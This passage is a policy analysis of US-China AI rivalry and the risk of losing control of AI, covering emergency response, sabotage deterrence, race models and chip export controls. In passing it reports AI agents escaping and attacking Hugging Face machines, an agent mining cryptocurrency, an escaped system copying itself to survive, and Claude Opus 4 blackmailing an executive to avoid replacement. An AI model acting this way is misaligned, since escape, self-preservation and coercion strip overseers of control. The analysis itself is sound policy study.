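If the analysts waited for a second, independent sign with the same error rates, the probability would rise to about 67 percent. But a system running in one place might spread to many while they waited. The right threshold therefore depends on the response, since a 4 percent chance is easily high enough to justify calling Beijing but far too low to justify attacking a data center.

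### Federal preparedness

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides the government's task into detecting a threat, informing senior officials, and responding, and it identifies gaps at every stage. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to report safety test results, but a company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test did not have to tell anyone. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to call, and a senior official might not see why a model that was good at AI research was a security problem. The government also had no plan for such an emergency.

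Wasil and colleagues recommended regular interviews with AI companies' employees, a hotline staffed by specialists, an AI emergency office and regular drills. They also wanted the government to station auditors inside AI companies, as it stations inspectors at nuclear plants. These measures would help mostly with American laboratories. In the paper's main scenario, officials spend the first 48 hours halting work on the dangerous system, securing its weights and convening experts. If the laboratory were in China, American officials could still convene experts, but they would need Beijing's help to halt the work or secure the weights.

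Another of their scenarios does involve a foreign laboratory. An American developer pauses work on a powerful model because its safeguards aren't ready, and a foreign government steals the weights, probably with an insider's help. That government then tries to build more powerful systems and loses control. The best chance to prevent this loss of control would be at the American company, before the theft. Somani and colleagues likewise recommend better protection for model weights.

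President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, published that July, called on the intelligence agencies to work with CAISI, the Energy Department and White House offices to collect and share information about foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. It also called for adding AI to the government's procedures for responding to cyber incidents. The intelligence work could provide information that interviews and hotlines at home could not. But an agency could do that work by measuring how capable Chinese models are, without examining whether their developers can control them.

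Since then the government has added voluntary testing of frontier models and the Super Intelligence Force. CNAS (2025) argued that because the dangers are so uncertain, the government should concentrate on understanding them and responding quickly. *AI Security Policy*, from The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, objects that the federal government has no plan for what to do when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. It adds that no US agency can verify where the most powerful chips are or what is running on them. California and the European Union require companies to report AI incidents, and New York will from January 2027, but these reports would not show officials how to respond to an AI system's escape from a Chinese laboratory.

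### Warning the other government

A warning is the easiest response to make and to take back. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Chinese officials are therefore supposed to prepare for such an event, and the new incident channel lets US officials reach them.

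Deciding what to say would be harder. If American spies had seen the copying on the sixth day from inside the Chinese company's network, a detailed warning would reveal their access, but a vague one might sound like a trick to make the company abandon its best training run. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI discovered that they were investigating the same attack only when they compared evidence, so a useful warning would probably have to include technical details that intelligence agencies prefer to keep secret.

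The United States could also ask international bodies for help. Chatham House notes that these bodies can activate emergency procedures without waiting for every state to agree. It suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and that a United Nations technology office could write procedures for cross-border incidents. These bodies could steady markets or pass on information, but they could not force a Chinese company to shut down an AI system.

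### Cutting off computers and networks

Developers already run large models across several data centers, according to the Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI*, so there is no single machine to unplug. In the imagined case, American officials could ask cloud companies to stop any copies running on American-owned servers, some of which are abroad. They would need help from other governments to stop copies on other servers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that countries with little money for monitoring may take much longer to notice a deceptive system, so the last copies might survive in countries that never built a frontier model.

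Officials could also disconnect the machines that an escaped system might take over. Players in the RAND exercise wanted to do this but did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Some thought that robots and vehicles would need physical shutdown switches, which would be costly to add to machines already in use. Two groups discussed how such switches would affect security and civil rights. A hacker, or the escaped system itself, could also try to use any switch that the government can operate remotely.

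Cutting China's internet connections to the rest of the world would do little to contain an AI once copies of it were running outside China. It would also make it harder for American and Chinese engineers to compare evidence, and Beijing might mistake it for the start of an attack.

### Repairing defenses

Defenders can take some measures before they know who or what is attacking. The RAND players called these "no-regret" options because they would be useful whether the culprit was China, a terrorist group or an AI system. The options included strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, and isolating data centers that might be compromised.

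*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), proposes a strategy of resilience, in which the United States prepares to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes rather than relying on winning the race or slowing it down. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, it calls for immediate investment to reduce the number of ways an AI system could attack.

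The main problem with leaving this work until an emergency is that AI agents can spread faster than some defenders can patch. In July, OpenAI's agents spread from one Hugging Face machine to several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A power company may need weeks to test a software patch and install it without causing a blackout. Patching after an escape would help most with systems the attacker had not reached, so work done years earlier would be worth much more.

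### Sabotage before the event

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to stop dangerous projects before an AI escapes. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, each state deters its rivals from pursuing superintelligence by threatening to disable their projects.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state watching a rival approach superintelligence has reason to intervene, because it can expect the rival either to control the system and dominate everyone else or to lose control and put everyone in danger. The state could begin with spying and covert sabotage, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the rival's data centers. If every government expects this response, none should think it worthwhile to try to build superintelligence.

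MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in timing. A nuclear power can retaliate after an enemy attacks, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds, so it must know how far a secret project has progressed.

Suppose that a government would gain G if its AI project succeeded and lose L if a rival sabotaged it, and that p is the chance of successful sabotage. The government will go ahead if (1 − p)G is greater than pL. If the rival has an 80 percent chance of noticing the project in time, and the same chance of then disabling it, p is 0.64, and the threat of sabotage deters the government only if the gain is less than about 1.8 times the loss. A government would probably expect a much larger gain than that if it thought the project would let it dominate the world. It would be easier to deter if it thought it might lose control of its own system, because it would then expect to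 gain less.

A rival can see a large data center being built, but from outside, chips used for AI research look much like chips used to answer customers' questions. An improvement in training methods might be invisible. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on espionage to learn what can't be seen from outside, and suggest inspections, perhaps carried out by AI so that inspectors learn fewer secrets. But the isolated data centers and strict access rules that Wasil and colleagues recommend would protect a model's weights from theft and also make the project harder for a rival to observe or sabotage.

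States would also have to agree, at least roughly, on what justifies an attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are most concerned about recursive self-improvement that runs with little human involvement. But companies are automating their research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when they reach that point. A defender of MAIM can reply that nuclear powers never defined all their red lines either, and that uncertainty may make governments more cautious. That is plausible for governments trying to stay well away from a red line, but less reassuring when their companies move a little closer to it every month.

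The danger of escalation is at least as serious. Beijing might see an American attack on a Chinese data center as an act of war, just as the RAND players would have seen a deadly Chinese cyberattack as one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that governments make the steps of escalation clear in advance and build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. A government could still feel obliged to retaliate for an attack on a remote site.

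Covert sabotage could also make a loss of control harder to recognize. The developers of ROME, the agent that mined cryptocurrency, at first suspected an ordinary security breach. If Chinese engineers knew that American agencies were sabotaging their training runs, they might blame the Americans for something their own AI agents were doing. They would then lose time looking for an intruder, and their government might wrongly retaliate against the United States.

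Threats of this kind would not work on the escaped system. Deterrence requires an opponent that has something to lose and expects to lose it if it acts. A system with copies in several countries might not be deterred by the loss of any one data center. If it were trying to survive, a threat to destroy it would give it another reason to make more copies. MAIM can influence only the people who decide whether to build such a system, and only if they recognize the risk. In July, OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, so no threat of retaliation could have persuaded it to stop them in time.

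## Does the argument favour outpacing China or mutual restraint?

People who accept the shared-vulnerability argument can still disagree about what the United States should do. Some conclude that it must stay ahead of China, because a country whose AI systems are ahead can spend some of its lead time on safety, and because they don't want a less careful rival to develop more capable systems first. Others conclude that both countries should hold back, because a race tempts each to take risks and a failure by either could hurt both.

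The same person can support both outpacing China and mutual restraint. Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after attending President Trump's inauguration in 2025, telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Later that year Wang co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", which compared the AI race to Russian roulette.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

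A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on Δ, its advantage in capability over the second team. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. It would then have roughly an s − Δ chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to it. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if

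s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can afford a safety level of Δ/e. If it takes more precautions than that, the second team has reason to gamble.

Both sides of the debate could cite this formula. If, for illustration, the leader has an advantage of 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Either doubling the advantage or halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60 percent. But if the United States doubled its advantage in a way that also doubled the enmity, it would gain no safety.

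The second team need not be Chinese, since in 2026 a leading American company's closest competitor is usually another American company. A lead of several months over China gives a company little room for caution if it expects a domestic competitor to overtake it within weeks.

Knowing more about rivals can also make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random from a range. If that range is as wide as the range of safety levels, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

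| Invented case | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 42% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% |

A team that knows its rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Inspections between countries would therefore be safer if inspectors checked whether each side is keeping to agreed limits without revealing how good its models are. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

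In the model, the race ends as soon as one team wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, a Chinese laboratory could finish its system six months after an American one and then lose control of it.

### What a lead is worth

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one. It has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its system if it finishes as fast as it can. Each month it first spends on safety lowers that chance by the same amount, down to 5 percent if it spends all six. The Chinese developer's risk is 15 percent, and the two risks are independent.

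| Months the leader spends on safety | Risk if the rival then stops | Risk of at least one loss of control if the rival carries on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 23.5% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 21.4% |
| 6 | 5% | 19.3% |

A lead over China lowers the risk of losing control only if the developer uses the extra time to proceed more carefully. A developer that rushes anyway faces the same 10 percent risk whether it is six months or six years ahead.

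Building first does not remove the risk from the rival's system either. If the Chinese developer carries on, the total risk is 1 − (0.95 × 0.85), or about 19.3 percent, even if the Americans use their whole lead. If the Americans never built a system, the total risk would be 15 percent. For building first to reduce the total risk, the chance that it makes the rival stop must be at least 30 percent if the leader uses all six months of its lead, and 63 percent if it uses none.

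The 5 percent case is also the hardest to achieve. A developer that spends its whole six-month lead on safety finishes at the same time as its rival, so it has no time left to persuade or force the rival to stop. If it spends only three months on safety, it has three left to do so, but its own risk is 7.5 percent.

If an agreement gave both developers enough time to cut their risks to 5 percent each, the total risk would be 9.75 percent. That is lower than in any case where the rival carries on, but higher than if the leader is careful and the rival stops. The leader could achieve the same 9.75 percent without an agreement if it shared its safety methods and the rival used them properly.

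### The Manhattan Trap

A country whose superintelligence gave it a decisive military advantage could force other countries to stop developing their own. Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give this advantage, then try to show that the advantage makes racing self-defeating.

If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with a limited strike on data centers or chip factories. Rivals will keep up if their spies can steal the leading country's research, but blocking the theft gives them more reason to use force. Even if the leading country avoided war, it might lose control of the system. If it kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier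 and could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman infer from these dangers that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will. This differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with a game. As their text describes it, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability p expects 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back if p is above one in nine, about 11 percent. This is why they think verification, the means by which each state checks on the other, could work even if it were far from perfect.

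Much depends on the value of 2 that Katzke and Futerman assign to racing alone. Suppose a government valued sole control of superintelligence at 20 and failure at 0, and thought it had a 60 percent chance of success. Racing against a rival that held back would then be worth 12, more than the 10 it could get from mutual restraint, and an agreement would be much harder to keep. Both countries will prefer restraint only if the dangers of racing are large enough to outweigh what each government thinks it would gain by winning. Katzke and Futerman are therefore too quick to write that a non-negligible chance of war, lost control or political upheaval is enough.

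Their argument also depends on the decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner describes an economic route to one in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Robots would automate factories, the leading country's economy would far outgrow the others within a decade, and its industry could produce billions of drones. But this route would give rivals years to respond.

Fearon, in his essay for Perry World House and RAND, doubts that AI could give any country a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power. Nobody could test such an attack in the real world, and the defender could use decoys or keep its systems off computer networks. If he is right, the United States could survive coming second, which weakens the case for racing. It also weakens the argument that racing is self-defeating, since China would have less reason to attack. But even if the United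 States won the race, it could not count on making China stop. Karl Mueller adds in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, so a country could still start a war because it wrongly believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

Two other contributors disagree about speed. Miles Brundage argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety, with worse consequences as AI improves. Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable, because the dangerous period is the one before artificial general intelligence arrives, when governments don't know what their rivals can do and could start a war by miscalculation. A shorter race might reduce that risk, but it would leave engineers less time to learn how to control the AI they were building.

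### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,300 signatures by September, according to the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The letter warned that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" and asked the US government to support international efforts to set the pace of automated AI development, but did not say how. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter.

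Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wanted to slow AI development because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group with similar aims could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

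He wanted companies to keep training models but take the time they needed to make them safe. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's would check that they had done so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, with governments helping them overcome any legal obstacles. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei would not have American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, because Chinese projects could then move ahead and endanger national security (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). Yet he also thinks that "an extra year or two" of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, which is longer than the current lead of about seven months.

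Amodei hopes to make up the difference by widening the lead, partly through stricter chip controls, and by reaching limited agreements with Beijing. But he expects the lead to widen over three to five years and fears a catastrophic attack within one. On his timeline, a Chinese slowdown matters more in the near future than a longer American lead, unless the forecast of an attack is wrong.

In November he returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejected a pause as infeasible and also undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also acknowledged a drawback to Anthropic's strategy of influencing other companies by staying ahead of them, because "being ahead also accelerates the field".

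### Replies that invoke China

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks falling behind is the greater danger. In June, he said, "The biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us" (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He ranked that risk above safety and job losses, and said China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead. On September 8, he said America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Trump dismissed Amodei's proposal a few days later, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

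That reply is strongest against a long pause by the United States alone, which neither Amodei nor the employees had asked for, and weaker against short delays. OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 lasted about 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all of the company's work, they would have used up only about an eighth of a seven-month lead. The Center for American Progress points out that the Trump administration itself kept two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks.

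The think tank also observes that Bessent's reason for refusing to pause assumes that China would refuse too, and that American officials could check this by asking. In its view, the two governments need to recognize a common danger but do not need to trust each other. It suspects that the Chinese Communist Party fears a rushed American model more than a rushed Chinese one. If so, Beijing would value American restraint.

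*Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a Brookings podcast with its experts Elham Tabassi and Kyle Chan, also considers whether existential fears are overshadowing immediate threats. The answer affects how long a delay would be worthwhile. A few weeks may be enough to repair a faulty testing system, while Amodei thinks a year or two could usefully be spent on advancing alignment.

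Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favorably to Amodei's essay, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Its commercial interest could favor either racing or slowing down, because a leader loses sales if it slows down alone but may keep its position if everyone slows down.

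Bauschard (2026) agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume Americans will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances. Katzke and Futerman make much the same point about superintelligence.

Other critics question the deadline. In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper that argued democracies must lead in AI and presented two scenarios for 2028. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in the newsletter ChinAI, disputes the paper's assumption that the next two years will decide the contest. If the contest lasts much longer, losing a few months to safety work matters less.

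The Chinese response suggests how widening the lead over China might increase enmity. Chen, in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*, reports that the state-backed Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" and claimed that excluding China from AI innovation would itself raise the risk of losing control. A tabloid editorial is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders intend, but enmity would matter because Amodei's plan needs their cooperation as well as a longer lead over them.

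### When each inference holds

The case for outpacing China is sound if American developers are more careful than Chinese ones, spend their lead on safety, and can then get China to stop or to adopt their methods. Little evidence supports the first condition, since the publicly known break-ins of 2026 all involved American companies. Outside evaluators could help establish the second, but American companies would also have to slow down together, or the most cautious would lose ground to the others. The third is the most doubtful, because Chinese laboratories have kept building despite trailing since 2023. An American superintelligence might be able to make them stop, but only if its developers kept control of it and it gave the United States the decisive advantage that Fearon doubts.

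For restraint to work, both governments must prefer it to winning alone, and each must be able to detect serious cheating before it is too late. They must also use the time gained for safety, and no third country or company can be close enough to overtake them. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to stand out from ordinary AI work and to be separate from the economy, which would make it easier to inspect. This expectation is less convincing now that companies are using the models they sell to automate their own research. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose earlier work on arms control Katzke and Futerman rely on, argue in the Perry World House and RAND volume that AI's civilian and military uses are too alike and too closely connected for traditional arms control.

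Cheating would matter less under a narrower agreement. Amodei suggests agreements limited enough that breaking one would not give a country an overwhelming military advantage. The United States and China could then cooperate on some dangers while still competing, but their engineers would not gain much extra time.

A lead can also help bring about restraint. Bessent believes that the US lead brought China into talks. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a short version of "The Manhattan Trap", urges Trump to force China to negotiate by opposing any attempt to build superintelligence, at home or abroad. Restraint at home is essential to the bargain, because Beijing would have little reason to slow its own laboratories while American ones pulled further ahead.

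## Do chip export controls lower the worldwide risk of losing control?

Export controls are the main way the United States can hold back Chinese AI development without Beijing's agreement. They probably delay the most capable Chinese systems by some months. This delay makes a loss of control less likely worldwide only if someone uses the time to reduce that risk, and officials designed the controls mostly with military power in mind.

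### The controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, the Biden administration began requiring licenses to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, later said the controls targeted chips "critical for military advantage". Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips, made weaker versions for China. BIS banned one of these, the H800, in October 2023, but Nvidia could still sell another, the H20. In December 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, and to more chipmaking equipment (Covington, *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing*, 2024).

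Just before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses to export advanced chips worldwide. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* notes that the rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

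The Trump administration has gone back and forth on chip sales. It blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in December allowed the much more capable H200. Feith (2026) criticized this as drift in *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank.

Under conditions published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, BIS reviews each application to sell H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The exporter must certify that US customers have enough of the chips and that making more for China will not take factory capacity away from them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), sales to China also may not exceed half of sales to US customers, and the chips incur a 25 percent tariff when they pass through the United States.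 Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* adds that BIS still presumes refusal for re-exports of the same chips from other countries.

Few H200s reached China at first. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was also limiting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s but required them to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to late October. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China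 despite US approval*.

Financial Express, citing Reuters, also reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in sales, which would work out to $4,000 per chip, a small fraction of their price.

Chinese companies could also use American chips abroad. Feith says that when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it accidentally let Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries buy Blackwells, a generation of Nvidia chips more advanced than the H200. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance that such sales need a license wherever the subsidiary is (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). A Chinese company could still rent computing power from someone else's data center.

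On November 16, BIS restricted the renting of computing power to Chinese companies. Suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Data centers that already exceed it have 90 days to get a license. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a license, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to that list.

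The limit seems low enough to prevent frontier training. If 750 chips could each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak and ran at 40 percent of that speed, they would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations. A company could perhaps rent just under the limit from each of several data centers, but the rule counts linked centers together, so the company could not easily combine them for one large training run.

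The same rule formally ended the Diffusion Rule, including its restriction on model weights. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the new rule.

### A safety argument among military and economic ones

Most defenders of the controls do not mention loss of control. Feith is concerned with precision warfare, surveillance and American companies' share of world markets. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), argues that AI data centers will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

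In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued for the controls on grounds of national power. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips. If China could get them, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies would lead, perhaps for a long time, because AI can help build better AI. But that process, recursive self-improvement, is also one of the main ways safety researchers expect people to lose control. Amodei does not explain in the essay how the leading country would avoid this.

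His co-founder Jack Clark came closer to a safety argument that June. In *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, his testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Clark (2025) described a test in which the model Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Models from every major laboratory did similar things when tested. Clark said of this kind of risk, "We can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China", and his first recommendation was to strengthen chip controls.

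The break-ins of 2026 make the first half of that sentence less convincing. The second half is reasonable, because American regulators have no authority over a Chinese laboratory and can influence it mainly by restricting what it can buy.

Paul Triolo, a critic of Washington's AI race, traces the controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can control AI development by restricting hardware. He writes in The Cairo Review that AI alignment researchers developed the idea. Clark helped write an influential 2018 report that drew attention to compute. Triolo thinks the concern about terrorists and other misusers was legitimate, but that applying compute governance to China was a mistake.

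### Four ways controls might make AI safer

Export controls could lower the risk most directly by reducing the number of developers able to train the riskiest systems. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. According to *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026), all Chinese organizations together own about a fifth as much AI compute as Google.

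But a fifth of Google's compute would be plenty for one very large project. Mahmood, of the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, thinks Beijing may respond to the shortage by pooling chips and researchers under state control. That would leave fewer Chinese developers, but the state-controlled project might be more secretive and under more pressure to catch up, so the risk wouldn't necessarily fall.

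Controls might also lengthen the American lead. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei argued that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build powerful AI more carefully. This works only if American companies use the buffer that way.

A third possible benefit is bargaining power. Triolo quotes supporters of the controls who hope to isolate adversaries until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". Washington could offer chips in return for safety commitments, such as outside testing of frontier models, but each trade would give up some of the delay. It could also allow sales without getting anything in return. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in November that he might allow Blackwell sales in two or three years, once better chips were available. He was talking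 about the chips' age, not about anything China would do in return.

China also has bargaining power. In 2025, the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by a blacklisted company. Feith says the administration shelved this rule after China threatened to retaliate.

Finally, chips could help with verification. Training a frontier model takes so many chips, from so few manufacturers, that a government with good sales records would know roughly who could train one. Data center operators could also check what their customers are doing. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues) examines 775 data center projects outside the United States in light of an earlier proposal that these operators enforce government rules on AI companies. The November rule already moves in this direction by requiring exporters to keep records of how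 data centers screen their customers.

These records can be wrong. The New York Times visited the registered address of New Matrix, a Chinese company that BIS had approved to receive H200s, and found an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Smuggled chips and chips made by Huawei do not appear in the records. Controls therefore help verification as long as China depends on American chips and buys them openly, but they also give Chinese companies reasons to stop buying openly.

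### How much delay a chip shortage causes

Suppose the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold every year in both China and America, but Chinese laboratories always have a tenth as much as American ones. Chinese laboratories would reach today's American level once their compute had grown tenfold, which would take log 10 ÷ log 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

Better algorithms shorten the delay because developers need less compute for the same result. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, each laboratory's effective compute grows fifteenfold annually, and the delay is log 10 ÷ log 15 years, or about 10 months.

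| Chinese compute compared with American | Delay if only compute grows | Delay if algorithms improve too |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 5 months | 3 months |
| One fifth | 12 months | 7 months |
| One tenth | 17 months | 10 months |
| One fiftieth | 29 months | 17 months |
| One hundredth | 34 months | 20 months |

The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Amodei cited his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year but guessed in 2025 that the rate had risen to about fourfold. A tenfold shortage gives a delay of 13 months at the lower rate and nine months at the higher one.

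The delay grows over time if the controls slow China's compute growth as well as reducing the amount it starts with. If Chinese compute grew threefold a year while American compute grew fivefold, a delay of 12.6 months would lengthen to 15.4 months after a year.

### Why the real gap is smaller

If Chinese laboratories had only Huawei's chips, they would have 1 or 2 percent of American capacity and, by the calculation, would be 17 to 20 months behind. They have trailed by about seven months on average, which is the lag expected from a fivefold shortage.

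Part of the explanation is that they have many American chips. Feith cites a middle estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One federal indictment alleges a single scheme worth $2.5 billion. In 2025, Amodei argued that a million chips would be physically hard to smuggle, though he thought no control could stop a few tens of thousands. The middle estimate is below a million but far above tens of thousands.

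Other chips arrived legally. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Nvidia chips in early 2025. Amodei thought that they included H800s shipped before the 2023 ban, H20s that were still legal, and some H100s that must have been smuggled. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Hürriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs* cites an October estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that rented chips abroad could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. The estimate predates the new rule.

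Chinese engineers also use their chips well. DeepSeek reported that the training run for its V3 model cost about $6 million. Amodei called some of its methods impressive but thought the cost was in line with the industry's usual progress, since V3 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older. He said American companies would adopt the same methods and spend the savings on larger models. Efficient methods therefore help a laboratory that is short of chips, but its competitors can copy them.

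Distillation probably narrows the gap further. Mahmood cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese developers had more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. He argues that China could hardly have stayed a few months behind so consistently by innovating independently. But in the calculation above, the delay stays constant without any distillation because both countries' compute grows at the same rate, so a consistent gap is weak evidence that China relies on distillation. Mahmood also says that nobody can easily estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

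By the same rough arithmetic, the November rule would add about 1.8 months to Chinese laboratories' delay if it took away a third of their compute. The effect would be larger for a company that does most of its training abroad. Feith's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025. If 600,000 H200s really are in Hong Kong, letting them all into mainland China would have shortened the delay by a little over a month.

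Closing every route at once would matter more. Congress is considering bills that address most of them, and Feith urged senators to pass all the bills.

| Bill | What it would do | Likely bearing on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Put limits on the best chips into law and make Commerce notify and certify to Congress before approving sensitive licenses | Preserves the delay, but makes chips harder to trade for safety commitments |
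| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers add technical measures that detect diversion | Reduces smuggling and could help verification |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export-control law to rented compute | Gives limits on renting a firmer legal basis |
| MATCH Act | Press Japan and the Netherlands to match US limits on chipmaking equipment | Slows China's production of its own chips |
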